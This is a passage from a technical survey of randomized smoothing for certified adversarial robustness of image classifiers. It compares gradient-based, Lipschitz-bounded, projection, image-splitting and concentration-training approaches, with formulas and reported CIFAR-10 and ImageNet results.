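Measuring the gradient can increase the certified radius because the half-space has the steepest gradient possible for its P_A. At P_A = 0.9 that gradient has length 0.18/σ, so if the measured value is smaller, the half-space is ruled out. In the best case the gradient is zero, and the worst remaining classifier is correct between two parallel planes and wrong outside them. The radius then rises from 1.28σ to 1.64σ at P_A = 0.9, but only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ at P_A = 0.99. These radii do not depend on the dimension d, so even a perfect measurement of the gradient does not make the radius grow with image size.

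Li and colleagues compared Mohapatra and colleagues' published curves with their own and found the gains small, especially on ImageNet. Those curves used 200,000 samples per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet. One difficulty is that the gradient has as many coordinates as the image. At P_A = 0.9, the random part of a plain average of the correctly classified noise vectors from 100,000 ImageNet samples is about 1.2σ long, while the signal for a half-space is 0.18σ. Li and colleagues add that a certifier would need derivatives of every order to recover the smoothed classifier's true radius. With two classes, one ideally chosen second distribution would also recover it.

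### Building in a Lipschitz bound

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output changes by at most L times the distance that its input moves. A network whose class scores have this property can be certified without adding noise. If the true class leads the runner-up by a margin M, no perturbation shorter than M/(√2·L) can change the prediction.

Such a bound proves the exact concentration property in a ball of that radius, but the ball is usually far smaller than σ√d. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, the concentration radius is T = 194, and reaching it would require a margin of 274L.

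Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, combine the bound with smoothing. They replace the base classifier's hard vote for one class with graded scores between 0 and 1, because a hard vote jumps at the decision boundary and so has no finite L. The variance of a score under Gaussian noise is then at most σ²L². Steadier scores need fewer samples for the same precision, and Delattre and colleagues use a confidence bound that takes the observed variance into account:

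√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where S is the sample variance, n the number of samples and α the allowed error. The certifier subtracts this amount from the average score of the true class.

Using graded scores instead of hard votes reduces sampling error only slightly at the usual sample sizes. Suppose the true class has an average score of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100,000 copies and an error of 0.001, the bound supports a radius of 1.274σ, compared with 1.265σ for hard votes that are right 90% of the time. For a network with no variance, graded scores do slightly worse, because the second term of the bound alone limits the radius to about 3.6σ, compared with 3.8σ for hard votes.

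Any large gain must therefore come from other parts of the method. Delattre and colleagues also choose how to turn the network's outputs into scores, to trade margin against variance, and use both σ and L to bound how fast the smoothed scores can change. They report better certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including for networks that others had already trained.

Li and colleagues had argued against graded scores a year earlier. They wrote that if a network is right on more than half of the noisy copies, counting each top class as fully confident can only increase the radius. Their argument concerns certificates that ignore the Lipschitz constant L, so it may not hold for a network with a small L.

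Constraining the Lipschitz constant L usually lowers accuracy. Delattre and colleagues warn that forcing L down can restrict a network too much. Computing L exactly is intractable for common architectures, so designers use upper bounds that may be loose. Bounding L also requires access to the network's weights, whereas smoothing treats the classifier as a black box.

### Projecting the image first

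If the base classifier begins by projecting the image onto a known low-dimensional subspace, it ignores everything outside that subspace. The smoothed classifier's prediction then does not change as long as the part of δ inside the subspace is shorter than σΦ⁻¹(P_A), however long the part outside it is. The projection also reduces the noise that reaches the network, so the network may tolerate a larger σ.

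However, for a given P_A, projecting onto the subspace does not improve the certificate against perturbations that lie entirely inside it. This is a problem for ℓ∞ certificates, because an attack that brightens every pixel by s has ℓ2 length s√d, and a projection that preserves overall brightness does not shorten it.

Awasthi and colleagues developed this approach in 2020 for both norms. Li and colleagues report that Awasthi's team tested it for the ℓ∞ norm with the discrete cosine transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns. The approach improved the certificates but did not match the best results of the time. The difficulty is finding a projection with few dimensions that keeps enough of the image for accurate classification.

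### Splitting the image in two

Xia and colleagues split the image into two halves, each containing one diagonal of every 2 × 2 block of pixels, and smooth a separate network on each half. They enlarge each noisy half to the original size before classifying it.

To change the answer, an attacker has to lower the sum of the two networks' probabilities for the true class to 1. If the halves have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the lengths of the perturbations on the two halves must add up to at least

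σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The attacker does best by dividing this equally. Because the halves share no pixels, the squared lengths add, and the whole perturbation is shorter than the sum of its parts by a factor of √2. This gives the certified radius

(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With equal probabilities, the split method's radius is √2 times that of ordinary smoothing at the same σ, but each network receives only half the pixels. If neighbouring pixels carried the same information, half of them at noise level σ would be as informative as all of them at √2·σ, and ordinary smoothing at that higher level would certify the same radius. A fair comparison therefore gives the split method a noise level lower by a factor of √2. Xia and colleagues ran this comparison, using 0.18 for the split method and 0.25 for ordinary smoothing. The table gives accuracy without an attack and the average certified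 radius.

| Dataset and training | Whole image, σ = 0.25 | Two halves, σ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy copies | 76.2%, 0.43 | 83.4%, 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 75.5%, 0.55 | 77.8%, 0.57 |
| ImageNet, noisy copies | 67.0%, 0.48 | 70.6%, 0.51 |
| ImageNet, Consistency | 64.8%, 0.52 | 69.2%, 0.53 |

On ImageNet, splitting adds about four points of accuracy and 2% to 6% to the radius. At σ = 0.36 against 0.50, the accuracy gain is similar and the radius hardly changes. Part of the benefit may come from having two networks, since averaging several networks also improves ordinary smoothing. Splitting requires training and storing a second network, and two passes for every noisy copy.

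Xia and colleagues report larger gains with a diffusion model, an image generator that can remove noise before classification. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, certified accuracy rises from 46.2% to 53.4%. But they recombine the two noisy halves before removing the noise, so each network's input depends on the whole perturbation, while the theorem requires it to depend on only one half. They justify this by assuming that an adversarial perturbation has little influence on the diffusion model. Without that assumption, the factor of √2 disappears. The results in the table above do not depend on it.

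### Training for concentration

Li and colleagues propose, as future work, training networks to be concentrated. Existing training methods are designed to produce a high P_A, which suits the Neyman-Pearson certificate. They believe that training tailored to DSRS could make DSRS the strongest method.

Their own training fitted the networks to the smoothing noise but did nothing in particular to keep errors out of the ball. The networks performed poorly when trained on the widely spread noise from the start, so the training schedule starts close to ordinary Gaussian noise and raises k step by step. On CIFAR-10, d/2 − k falls from 1,536 to 45 by epoch 50 and to about 7 by epoch 100.

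Shu and colleagues' results suggest how much training could matter. The table gives the average certified radius for the four CIFAR-10 networks they compared under DSRS at σ = 0.5.

| Training | η = 2 | η = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies with ordinary Gaussian noise | 0.437 | 0.489 |
| Copies with generalized Gaussian noise | 0.480 | 0.502 |
| Consistency, generalized Gaussian noise | 0.618 | 0.650 |
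| SmoothMix, generalized Gaussian noise | 0.662 | 0.695 |

For a network trained on inputs with added generalized Gaussian noise, raising the exponent η from 2 to 8 adds 0.022 to the radius, while switching to SmoothMix adds 0.182. The training objective therefore affects the radius more than the exponent does. None of these methods rewards concentration, so the table does not show what effect such a reward would have.

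The nearest recent work, Jin, Yi and Huang's *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), regularises the weights of smoothed classifiers that also average over random weight changes. They prove a bound on the error under attack. Both this bound and the certified radius depend on the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector. They then train with a penalty on correlations between a layer's outputs, which keeps the norms small, and report stronger certificates with little extra training time. Smaller spectral norms make the scores change more slowly and may move misclassified points farther from the image, but Jin and colleagues do not target a ball of radius σ√d or measure accuracy inside one.

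It is unclear whether anyone has trained a network for concentration. A direct approach would be to mix noise cut off at T into the training data, since errors on that noise lower Q_A. Even if the network then classified all 50,000 samples inside the ball correctly, the certified radius at P_A = 0.6 would be at most 3.6σ. Easy images already get about that radius from ordinary smoothing, so only images with a middling P_A stand to gain.

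A concentrated network would also do well under ordinary Gaussian noise at a slightly lower σ. Any test of concentration training should therefore compare DSRS with ordinary Gaussian smoothing of the same network at its best noise level.
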